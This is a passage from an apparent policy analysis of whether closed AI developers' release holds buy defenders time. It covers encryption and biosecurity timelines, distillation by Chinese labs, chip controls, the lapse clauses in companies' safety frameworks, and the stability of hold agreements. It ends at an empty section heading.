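That work was not finished by October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of critical flaw disclosures known as "Black October", with incident responders under strain. Lambert saw this partly as the system working, because organisations were putting more people and money into repairs. He also expected the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. This account can't show how much worse October would have been without Glasswing, but it suggests that five months gave defenders a useful start on a much longer job.

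### Encryption

Months of preparation can make software safer, but some defences take years. Arab News reports deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for replacing today's encryption in important systems, and Amodei expects defences against an engineered virus to take years. The table compares these times, counted from December 2026, with a lead of three to seven months.

| Defence | Time it takes | How much fits into the lead |
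|---|---|---|
| Repairing one serious open-source flaw | Two weeks on average | All of it |
| Normal wait before a flaw becomes public | 90 days | All of it, if defenders start early |
| New encryption for large organisations and critical systems | About four years | A seventh at most |
| New encryption for small businesses | Perhaps eight years | Less than a tenth |
| Defence against an engineered virus | Years | Probably a small part |

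Encryption became an urgent example on 2 December 2026, when America's National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The same day, eight companies backed the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by ordinary computers and future quantum computers. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

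After consulting the companies, the NSA and two other American government bodies judged that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate, widespread threat to cryptography. Britain's government also saw no imminent risk to everyday encryption. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption, though it could not yet support a practical attack. Arab News does not say whether this was one of the advances the NSA meant.

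The agencies and companies did not publicly identify the affected systems or explain how much weaker the discoveries make them. Cloudflare's chief executive said he had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal", but gave no details. These statements do not support claims that AI has already broken the encryption of banks or messaging apps.

A delay in decryption offers limited protection because attackers can record traffic now and read it later. When two computers connect, they exchange information to agree on a secret key. An eavesdropper can see that exchange but would have to solve a very hard mathematical problem to work out the key. If the eavesdropper saves the exchange and the encrypted messages, a better method or computer may reveal the key years later. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

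A software patch protects a computer from the moment someone installs it. Similarly, new encryption protects only the messages people send after they switch to it, not copies an eavesdropper already has.

Suppose a hospital sends a medical record in 2026 that has to stay private for 20 years, and someone saves a copy of the encrypted transmission. The hospital switches to new encryption in 2031, and attackers learn to break the old kind in 2033. The record is readable for the last 13 of its 20 years. If a hold delays the attackers by six months, the record is exposed for 12½ years instead, and every other message sent and copied before the switch is still exposed too. If the hospital switches six months earlier, everything it sends in those six months stays protected.

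So for recorded traffic, how soon organisations replace their encryption matters most. Withholding details of a discovery can help a little, since some secrets stop mattering before anyone can read them. A public warning may help more, if it persuades organisations to move sooner, but other researchers and hostile governments also learn from it that there is something to find. The eight companies accepted that drawback when they publicly supported the government's guidance without describing the discoveries.

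American and British officials aim to finish the change by the start of 2031, and the European Union plans to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. Daniel Gardham of the University of Surrey told Arab News that 2035 might be acceptable for a small business like a bakery. If an open-weight model could repeat the relevant discoveries seven months after a closed one, even large organisations would be more than three years from their deadline. A single hold could not cover that period, but the companies' private disclosure could help governments decide which systems to replace first.

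### Biology

Defences against biological attacks vary more in how long they take, and few have a public timetable. Toner proposes better monitoring of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. A government with money and willing suppliers could buy masks within months. A universal flu vaccine still requires research, which may not succeed in time even if the length of the lead is known.

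Screening orders for synthetic DNA is closer to a software repair, because the basic method already exists. Companies that make DNA to order can compare requested sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. But an attacker can order from any supplier that does not screen. Getting every supplier to screen requires rules, inspections and agreement between countries, which may take years even if the software is ready.

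These defences also do not depend on access to the newest closed model the way Project Glasswing did. A browser maker can use a restricted model to find exactly which line of code to repair. Biologists may be able to use one to help design a treatment, but people still have to test the treatment, make sure doctors are confident it is safe, manufacture it and distribute it. Delaying a model's release by four months would not make most of those steps much faster.

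A short hold may still be worthwhile in biology if it prevents harm while it lasts, or if a particular defence is almost complete. Otherwise, Toner's point about forecasting is more useful than a hold. When she wrote, she thought it was already foreseeable that AI would help novices trying to make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. The time to begin work on screening and stockpiles was therefore before any developer had to decide whether to withhold a finished model.

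### Does withholding a model harm defenders?

Keeping a model from the public also keeps it from most of the people who could use it to protect themselves. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release, agree that defenders can also benefit from GLM-5.3.

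Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Anthropic. In May it reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had repaired only 75 serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2,100 probably include minor flaws. But Anthropic also attributed the difference to the businesses repairing their own code, whereas the open-source projects mostly relied on volunteers and a careful process of private reports. A company with its own programmers may therefore mainly need access to the model.

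Broad access would have helped the volunteers much less. They already had more reports than they could handle, and thousands of new users searching the same projects would have sent them many more. Restricted access can then help defenders as well as hinder attackers, because a small group can check reports and remove duplicates before passing them on. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

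Restricted access can also protect people who never use the model. When Mozilla fixes security flaws in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic chose its later partners with this in mind and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Giving these organisations access first is a reasonable use of a short head start if their customers receive the fixes before attackers get a similar model.

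That reasoning works for widely used software but not for organisations with unusual systems. A factory may run a program that one contractor wrote for it years ago, and no browser maker or cloud company will repair it. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then included roughly 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number.

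Defenders can also lose access to a model because of their nationality. Thorbecke's *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* describes how the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models, after which the company disabled access to them. The order applied even to people from allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Z.ai responded by promoting GLM-5.2 as a model that no government could switch off. A defender outside the United States may be safer depending on an open-weight model, even if it is somewhat weaker.

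Anthropic has also tried to reach more defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use its models without certain safeguards, and by sharing some of the tools that Glasswing partners developed. These measures mainly help organisations that have a security team to apply for access and act on the results. A small company without one would have trouble using Mythos Preview even if it were free. It depends on suppliers to send fixes and on someone to install them. In July, UK AISI and CAISI thought Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended business networks.

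## Does holding a model back use up the lead or preserve it?

The basic formula treats the lead as fixed, so a developer that withholds a model for four months of a six-month lead has two months left. But open-weight developers work faster partly because they learn from the models that closed developers release. If a closed model stays private, they may take longer to match it, so withholding it would use up some of the lead but also extend it. The available estimates suggest that this happens, though nobody has measured the size of the effect.

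### How followers draft

ChinaTalk calls this learning "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind others to face less wind. Holding a model back interrupts some forms of drafting much more than others.

The most discussed way for followers to learn from a stronger model is distillation. Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee that this means prompting one model to produce outputs that can serve as training data for another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses of the stronger model: generating practice material, providing chains of reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, removing errors from training data, and grading the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. Leading developers now spend more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.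 Followers can imitate the results with much less computing power. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's own best model.

Anthropic has accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months of 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other American agencies made similar accusations in September. In an earlier campaign, according to CNAS, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that followers particularly value the newest model. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports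 that Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture.

Holding a model back stops almost all distillation from it, although partners with restricted access could leak its outputs. Followers can still learn from older public models. Releasing a model with only its hacking functions blocked protects the developer much less, because followers can train on the model's other outputs.

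Followers also copy methods that someone else has shown to work. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Holding a model back only partly prevents this, because researchers still change jobs and talk to one another. A developer that announces what a withheld model can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, also encourages rivals to try the same thing.

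Developers continue to buy training material while a model is held back. Specialist companies sell datasets and practice environments, which are simulated tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new ones. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer them to more buyers some months later, at much lower prices. A follower that waits can spend the savings on something else, whether or not the leader has released its model.

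Theft also continues during a hold and may become more tempting, because a rival has no other way to get the model. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole capability at once. A government that stole them may keep them secret, which would end the lead over that country but not over open-weight models.

### How much drafting is worth

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis estimates how far behind Chinese developers would be without any of this. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It then uses a two-step estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

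The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

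80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* equates the effect of distillation with giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is the same estimate in another form, since if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, a fourfold one is worth 6.5. Epoch AI also thought distillation might reduce the computing power needed several-fold. According to Hindustan Times, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. It is encouraging that these estimates agree, but IFP and Epoch AI both rely on DeepSeek's experiments, so their estimates are not fully independent.

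The result depends heavily on how one converts computing power into time. At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, a 16-fold advantage would be worth about two years, and drafting would then account for well over a year. Parrack, however, estimates America's advantage at about ninefold, which at IFP's rate is worth only about ten months and leaves three or four months for drafting. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. ChinaTalk accepts that they innovate, but sees no reason why they should find better methods faster than laboratories with more chips.

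ChinaTalk also says its numbers may be too low. IFP counts only distillation, not the other forms of drafting, and the seven-month lag leaves out the time American models spend in the lab before release. ChinaTalk would add about two months for that time, but its headline figures don't include them.

ChinaTalk bases its argument about release delays on these estimates. If drafting saves Chinese developers six months, and American laboratories start holding their models for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two sides may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that longer delays would probably sustain the true gap and might widen it.

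The direction of this argument is convincing, but the size of the effect is less certain. The example assumes that followers lose a full month of progress for every month the leaders wait, but they would still have older public models, purchased data and their own research. The argument also concerns the lead over China, not the lead over open-weight models.

### Adding drafting to the formula

The basic formula can allow for this with one more quantity. The extension is this reference's own. Suppose each month of a hold delays the open-weight model by a fraction *f* of a month, where *f* is between 0 and 1. After a hold of *h* months, the open-weight model is due in month *L* + *fh* instead of month *L*, and the effective delay is

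*D* = min(*h*, *L* + *fh*).

The whole hold is effective as long as *h* is no more than *L* + *fh*, which means up to

*h* = *L* / (1 − *f*).

For a lead that would otherwise be four months, this gives:

| *f* | Longest hold that is fully effective |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months |
| 0.25 | 5.3 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months |
| 0.75 | 16 months |

With *f* at 0.5, the open-weight model is still two months away after four months of holding. Holding for two more months delays it by one more month, leaving it one month away. If the developer keeps holding, the open-weight model arrives in month eight. Holding for longer achieves nothing, because the model is already out. *L*/(1 − *f*) is therefore also the greatest possible effective delay, and the expression for *D* applies only up to that point.

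Even a modest *f* can matter if a defence is nearly finished. In the earlier example, a two-month lead was too short for a defence that took three months, and the hold was worth 12 units. If *f* is one third, the same lead supports a three-month hold, so the defenders finish and the hold is worth 78 units.

The larger values in the table are doubtful, because a hold cannot set followers back by more than they gain from drafting. Extending a lead from four months to eight would set them back four months, which is within IFP's estimate for distillation. Extending it to 16 would set them back 12 months, almost twice that estimate. On ChinaTalk's figures, even ending drafting completely would extend a seven-month lead only to 13 or 14 months.

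In principle, *f* could also be negative if customers who cannot buy the withheld model pay an open-weight developer instead, and that developer spends the money on catching up. ChinaTalk thinks the closed laboratories would lose revenue, but that Chinese laboratories would not necessarily gain it.

### What evidence would settle the value of *f*?

The most direct way to measure how much distillation helps would be to train a Chinese developer's model twice under the same conditions, once with distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outside researchers have neither the original model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores cannot replace the experiment. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be a result of distillation or of Chinese developers putting more effort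 into useful skills.

A cheaper experiment would be more relevant to a hold, since a hold keeps only the newest model from followers. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on outputs from the latest public model and another on outputs from its predecessor. The difference between the copies would indicate how much followers lose by learning from an older model, although the result might differ at full scale.

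Researchers can learn from past holds only by comparing many of them. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 194 days after Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview, assuming it could have done so in mid-February, and Anthropic held the model back for 114 of those days. If *f* was zero, the hold added nothing, and the lead in writing exploits would have been 194 days anyway. If *f* was 0.5, the hold added 57 days, and the lead would have been 137 days without it. Researchers can't determine *f* from this case alone because nobody knows when Z.ai would have caught up after a February release.

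Recent restrictions on distillation may offer a better test. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If open-weight models fall further behind on general tests in 2027, that would suggest distillation had helped them a great deal. But the American government also restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres from 19 November, which could cause a slowdown too. The timing of any slowdown might help to separate the two causes. Lin reports that Chan told VOA that limits on distillation are likely to affect interim updates sooner, because these depend on the later stages of training, while limits on computing power would mainly affect the big training runs behind new flagship models.

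Even an accurate average for *f* might be wrong for a particular dangerous skill. Distillation can be especially effective for narrow skills. Epoch AI's analysis of DeepSeek's experiments found that it reduced the computing power needed several-fold on a set of science questions and by multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. This suggests that *f* is high for a skill if followers can get outputs that demonstrate it. But closed developers already block many requests about hacking and biology, so followers get few such examples from a released model and would lose little if it were withheld.

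For hacking, *f* may be fairly high despite these blocks, because writing an exploit draws on general programming ability. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on coding by autonomous agents, made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic first disclosed. A developer can hide a model's reasoning, but users can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a follower can run the code to see whether it works. Results in laboratory biology are harder to check, so distillation probably helps less there, and *f* is probably lower.

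### Why slowing training is different

If a developer is seven months ahead and spends six months on training that would normally take three, its lead falls to four months, unless its followers slow down too. They probably would somewhat, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. Hindustan Times compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison is too strict if followers can make their own discoveries, but it explains why the leader might lose less than three months.

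ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would use up a large part of America's lead but probably not all of it. Each step in capability requires several times more computing power than the one before, so giving up a large share of chips sets developers back less than one might expect. At IFP's rate, halving the American laboratories' computing power would set them back a little over three months.

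Lighter rules would use up much less of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, estimates that the testing and disclosure rules then under discussion, and likely later demands such as outside audits, would add 1–2% to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. If the full advantage is equivalent to one to two years, as the post assumes, the loss is between three and six days.

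A release hold does none of this direct harm to research, and the developer can use the withheld model to speed its research up. The model can write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successor. The developer can also run research on chips that would have served customers. Followers can't use the withheld model in their own research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says Chinese laboratories use released American models this way.

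Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, withholds it until July, and uses it to finish the next one in July instead of September. The model the public gets in July is six months old, but the developer's lead on the next model has grown by two months, and outsiders may not know that the next model exists. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to become more important within a few years. Withholding a model for a long time also loses the developer revenue that could have paid for more chips, so internal use does not always widen the lead.

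This makes a hold easier for a company to accept than a slowdown, but less reassuring to everyone else. An agreement that covers only releases could delay public access to each capability while the most powerful systems improve faster. To know whether that was happening, outside evaluators would have to see how much computing power the developer gave to withheld models and what it used them for.

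### Can governments make the lead longer?

Anthropic argues that America and its allies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in 2028 if governments closed two loopholes. Chinese companies get American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and they get American capabilities through distillation. Chips matter most in this argument because Chinese companies cannot make enough advanced ones. Amodei thinks distillation lets them partly evade the chip controls because it needs less computing power than training from scratch.

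IFP's figures allow a rough check on this claim. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that rented overseas computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both entirely would lengthen a 6.5-month lag by almost three months, to a little over nine. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also reports an estimate of nine months. If distillation stopped completely as well, the lag would be about 16 months. Closing the chip loopholes alone would therefore leave the lag below Anthropic's range, and stopping distillation too would leave it well short of 24 months unless America's advantage in chips also kept growing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by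 the end of 2025. With that share, the chip controls would add about four months instead of three.

The effect on open-weight models could be greater than the national average suggests. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, but Hindustan Times considers the outlook much worse for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Lin reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November and may slip to early 2027 or later. These delays don't yet prove a lasting change, because middlemen may find data centres in other countries and Huawei's chips may fill part of the shortage during 2027.

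Limits on distillation are harder to enforce, because each request can look like ordinary use. Closed developers hide their models' reasoning and try to detect suspicious accounts. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its models refuse, and its measures against distillation may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. But resellers in China provide access through foreign accounts, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary.

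Even a 99% reduction may leave a useful amount of data. CNAS cites an estimate that the first 16 million disclosed exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, 1% of 180 million messages would contain about 17 to 45 billion tokens. That is more than the estimated 6.4 billion DeepSeek used in the stage of R1's training that relied on worked examples. Newer models may need more data than R1 did, and the tokens would be divided among several companies. However, once one company publishes a model trained on the data, the others can learn from that model.

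The benefits of release holds and limits on distillation partly overlap. If the limits worked perfectly, followers would learn little more from a released model than from a withheld one. *L* would then be longer but *f* would be close to zero, so an official should not add the full benefits of both together. Every hold depends on protecting weights from theft, because one successful theft could end the lead at once. That protection does not slow followers who distil models or do their own work.

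Advocates of open weights object less to action against distillation than to broad restrictions on open models. In their July letter, as Anthropic summarises it, they called for targeted legal and commercial frameworks and argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. Distillation is also a normal research technique. OpenAI sells tools for it, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to build its open model Olmo 3. A badly written ban could hurt legitimate developers while large operations avoided detection by using resellers.

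Commercial interests make both positions harder to judge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that such sharing was not part of the forum's stated purpose, and describes it as an effort to curb Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which signed the letter, wants to increase its chip sales to China. According to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia's chief executive argues that this would keep Chinese developers on American technology.

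Cutting followers off from leading models might also push them to do more original research. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would almost never put ByteDance ahead. If more laboratories reached that conclusion, America might gain months now and face stronger competition later, although a chip shortage would limit original research too.

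### Would any lead be large enough?

Qian doubts that a longer lead would persuade Washington to slow down. American models have stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index, but people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian attributes this to other worries. Some are about what goes into AI, such as talent, electricity and data. Others are about what happens after models are built, such as commercial success, the popularity of China's open-weight models and how widely its economy uses AI.

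She considers many of these worries weak or irrelevant to a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace missing chips. Because the fear has so many sources, a larger lead in model capability would not remove it.

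The record since 2023 supports her, since an average lead of seven months has not settled the matter, but it doesn't prove that a larger lead couldn't. The gap was once as small as four months, and an official could reasonably worry about losing a lead that small. Her argument is also about slowing development, where the main fear is losing the lead. Developers planning a hold can instead ask whether the lead lasts long enough for a particular job, such as repairing a set of browser flaws. A four-month lead may be enough for that, even if it doesn't reassure anyone in Washington.

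### Asking open-weight developers to wait

Closed developers could also ask open-weight developers to delay their releases. In the extended formula, each month the open-weight developer waits adds a full month to *L*, while each month the closed developer holds its model back adds only *f* of a month. With a four-month lead and *f* at 0.5, the longest useful hold is eight months. If the open-weight developer waits one month, that limit rises to ten.

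In *China’s Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. Companies still have to submit test results, though most of the testing concerns political and social content. An article that ChinaTalk published under the same title in July 2026 imagined that Beijing might allow a normal open release of a model as capable as Mythos, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep the model secret. The article also cited a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models.

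In August, Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 by only two weeks. A three-month wait would be harder for such a company. According to Hindustan Times, the smaller Chinese laboratories are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. Selling access through their own servers until they publish the weights would preserve some income and let them monitor early users.

Asking open-weight developers to wait would work only if all those near the front agreed. Even if the Chinese government required all its companies to wait, Amazon's Ergo would limit the lead to about six months unless American companies waited too.

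## Would closed developers keep such an agreement, and when would it lapse?

Closed developers could probably keep an agreement to hold back models for a few months, because everyone can see when a member breaks it by releasing a model, and rivals with finished models can respond within days. Closed developers' published safety policies are less reassuring. A company can loosen its commitments in response to any rival, closed or open, so they may lapse long before an open-weight model arrives.

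### The lapse clauses companies already have

A lapse clause lets a developer relax a safeguard or a hold when a rival offers the same capability without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking until the model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may lower that requirement if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards". To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

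A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

An open-weight release would count, since OpenAI does not distinguish between ways of releasing a model. It would also make the last condition easy to meet, because almost any closed service is more protective than a downloaded model. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, because a closed service could still help people who cannot run the open-weight model.

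OpenAI may not need the exception. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's release could therefore make weaker safeguards seem sufficient without any public announcement.

OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite may change the lapse clause.

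GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

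Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains a weaker promise. It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Because the promise requires clear evidence of a lead to take effect and lapses when Anthropic stops believing it has one, uncertainty about a rival's progress can prevent the delay or end it.

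The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The actual clause is narrower because it covers only "highly capable" models. "Highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI research by machines has probably doubled the pace of progress. A model that was merely excellent at hacking would not meet that definition, so the clause would not require Anthropic to withhold it, though Anthropic still could, as it did with Mythos Preview.

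Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. That part was plausibly the threshold for automated research, because METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But that estimate alone would not show that the threshold had been met, since Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research.

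Another of Anthropic's promises is closer to a mutual agreement. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it has done so. One open-weight release could remove that obligation, unless its publisher could show that the risk stayed contained after other people modified the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, approves decisions about particular models. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

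Google DeepMind's condition is looser. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not tie this warning to any particular event. Its corporate governance bodies decide whether the safety case for a model is adequate.

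In its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, Meta defines danger partly by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If people could already cause the same catastrophe with an open-weight model, Meta's model would not meet that test, so Meta might have no reason to begin a hold. Senior decision-makers review the assessment. Both frameworks predate the models of 2026, and each company can rewrite its own.

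| Company | What can loosen its commitment | Who decides | Does an open-weight release count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Company leadership | Yes |
| Anthropic | It no longer believes it has a significant lead in highly capable models | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, and so does a closed rival's progress |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | Corporate governance bodies | Probably |
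| Meta, 2025 version | Existing tools already make the same catastrophe possible | Senior decision-makers | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines for some of their danger thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices in biology with the tools available in 2021. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model's help with what a team could do using the best AI models of 2023. A new open-weight release therefore cannot bring a model back below such a threshold. It can only change how the company responds to a danger it has already recognised, which makes the decision easier for outsiders to question.

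None of these clauses is limited to open-weight models. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a closed rival will often trigger a clause before an open-weight model does. An agreement covering all the closed leaders would remove that reason to lapse, so it would require more of each company than its present policy does.

### Why a short hold might last

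A developer that withholds a model loses sales. Some customers wait, but others move to a closed rival or build their software around an open-weight model and may not return. The loss is smaller if the developer still has popular older models to sell, or lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone, as may have happened during the Mythos hold. The developer can also use the withheld model in its own research.

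The strongest temptation to break the agreement is the chance to be the only company selling. The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force a country to obey a treaty, so in his theory a treaty survives only if each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would react.

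Suppose there are ten countries. Reducing pollution costs a country 3.5 units and gives every country, including itself, 1 unit. No country will act alone, because it would spend 3.5 to gain 1. If four act together, each spends 3.5 and receives 4. If one left, the other three would each receive only 3 and would stop too, so none of the four leaves.

A treaty among five is better for its members but less stable. Each member receives 5 and pays 3.5, so it gains 1.5. But a member that leaves still receives 4 from the other four and pays nothing. The treaty therefore shrinks to four members, even though each of the ten countries would gain 6.5 if all took part.

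If the cost is 9.5, the effort is worthwhile only if all ten countries take part. The treaty is stable because any country that left would end it, but each member gains only 0.5. In this simple case, a broad treaty lasts when it achieves little. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that governments can also attract more members by asking less of each one. A country then saves less by leaving, so a milder penalty is enough to keep it in, and the other members are more likely to carry it out.

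A hold of a few months fits this theory fairly well because it requires little of developers. Their threat to respond to a violation is also easier to believe than it is in a pollution treaty. If one developer releases a withheld model, the others can recover their sales by releasing theirs, whereas countries that resume polluting because another has done so may harm themselves.

The speed of that response matters a great deal. Suppose several closed developers have equally good models ready. Each is better off by 10 units a month if they all wait than if they all sell, because it would rather lose some sales than risk a serious incident and the lawsuits or regulation that might follow. A developer that sells alone gains 90 units a month compared with waiting, until the others release their models. Let *t* be the months they take to respond and *T* the months left in the hold. Breaking the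 agreement pays if

90*t* > 10(*T* − *t*), or *T* < 10*t*.

If rivals need half a month to respond, a developer gains by breaking the agreement whenever fewer than five months remain. If they need three days, it gains only in the last month. Rivals could therefore make a breach much less attractive by finishing their safety tests and reserving the computing capacity in advance.

By the same calculation, companies would find it harder to keep an agreement to slow training, because a company could train in secret and its rivals might need three months to discover this and catch up. With the other numbers unchanged, a company would gain by breaking that agreement unless more than 30 months remained.

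The end of a hold is a problem even when rivals respond quickly. If everyone knows the final date, a company may release its model shortly before it, and a rival that expects this has a reason to release even earlier. Companies are less likely to release early if they expect to make similar agreements about later models and want the others to trust them. That trust has already suffered. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic made later coordination harder, among laboratories and between them and governments, by abandoning its earlier commitments. He also gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance.

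If Barrett's theory is right, a broad agreement might add little. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for about 114 days without one. If every company would wait that long anyway, a four-month agreement would change almost nothing. It would mainly affect companies that would otherwise release earlier, and those are the companies most likely to refuse to join.

One solution is a minimum participation rule. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption. A hold on AI models would need a stricter rule: it should begin only when every closed developer that has the capability, or is about to have it, has joined. Otherwise one outsider could take the members' customers and give the public access anyway.

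### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did in late 2026

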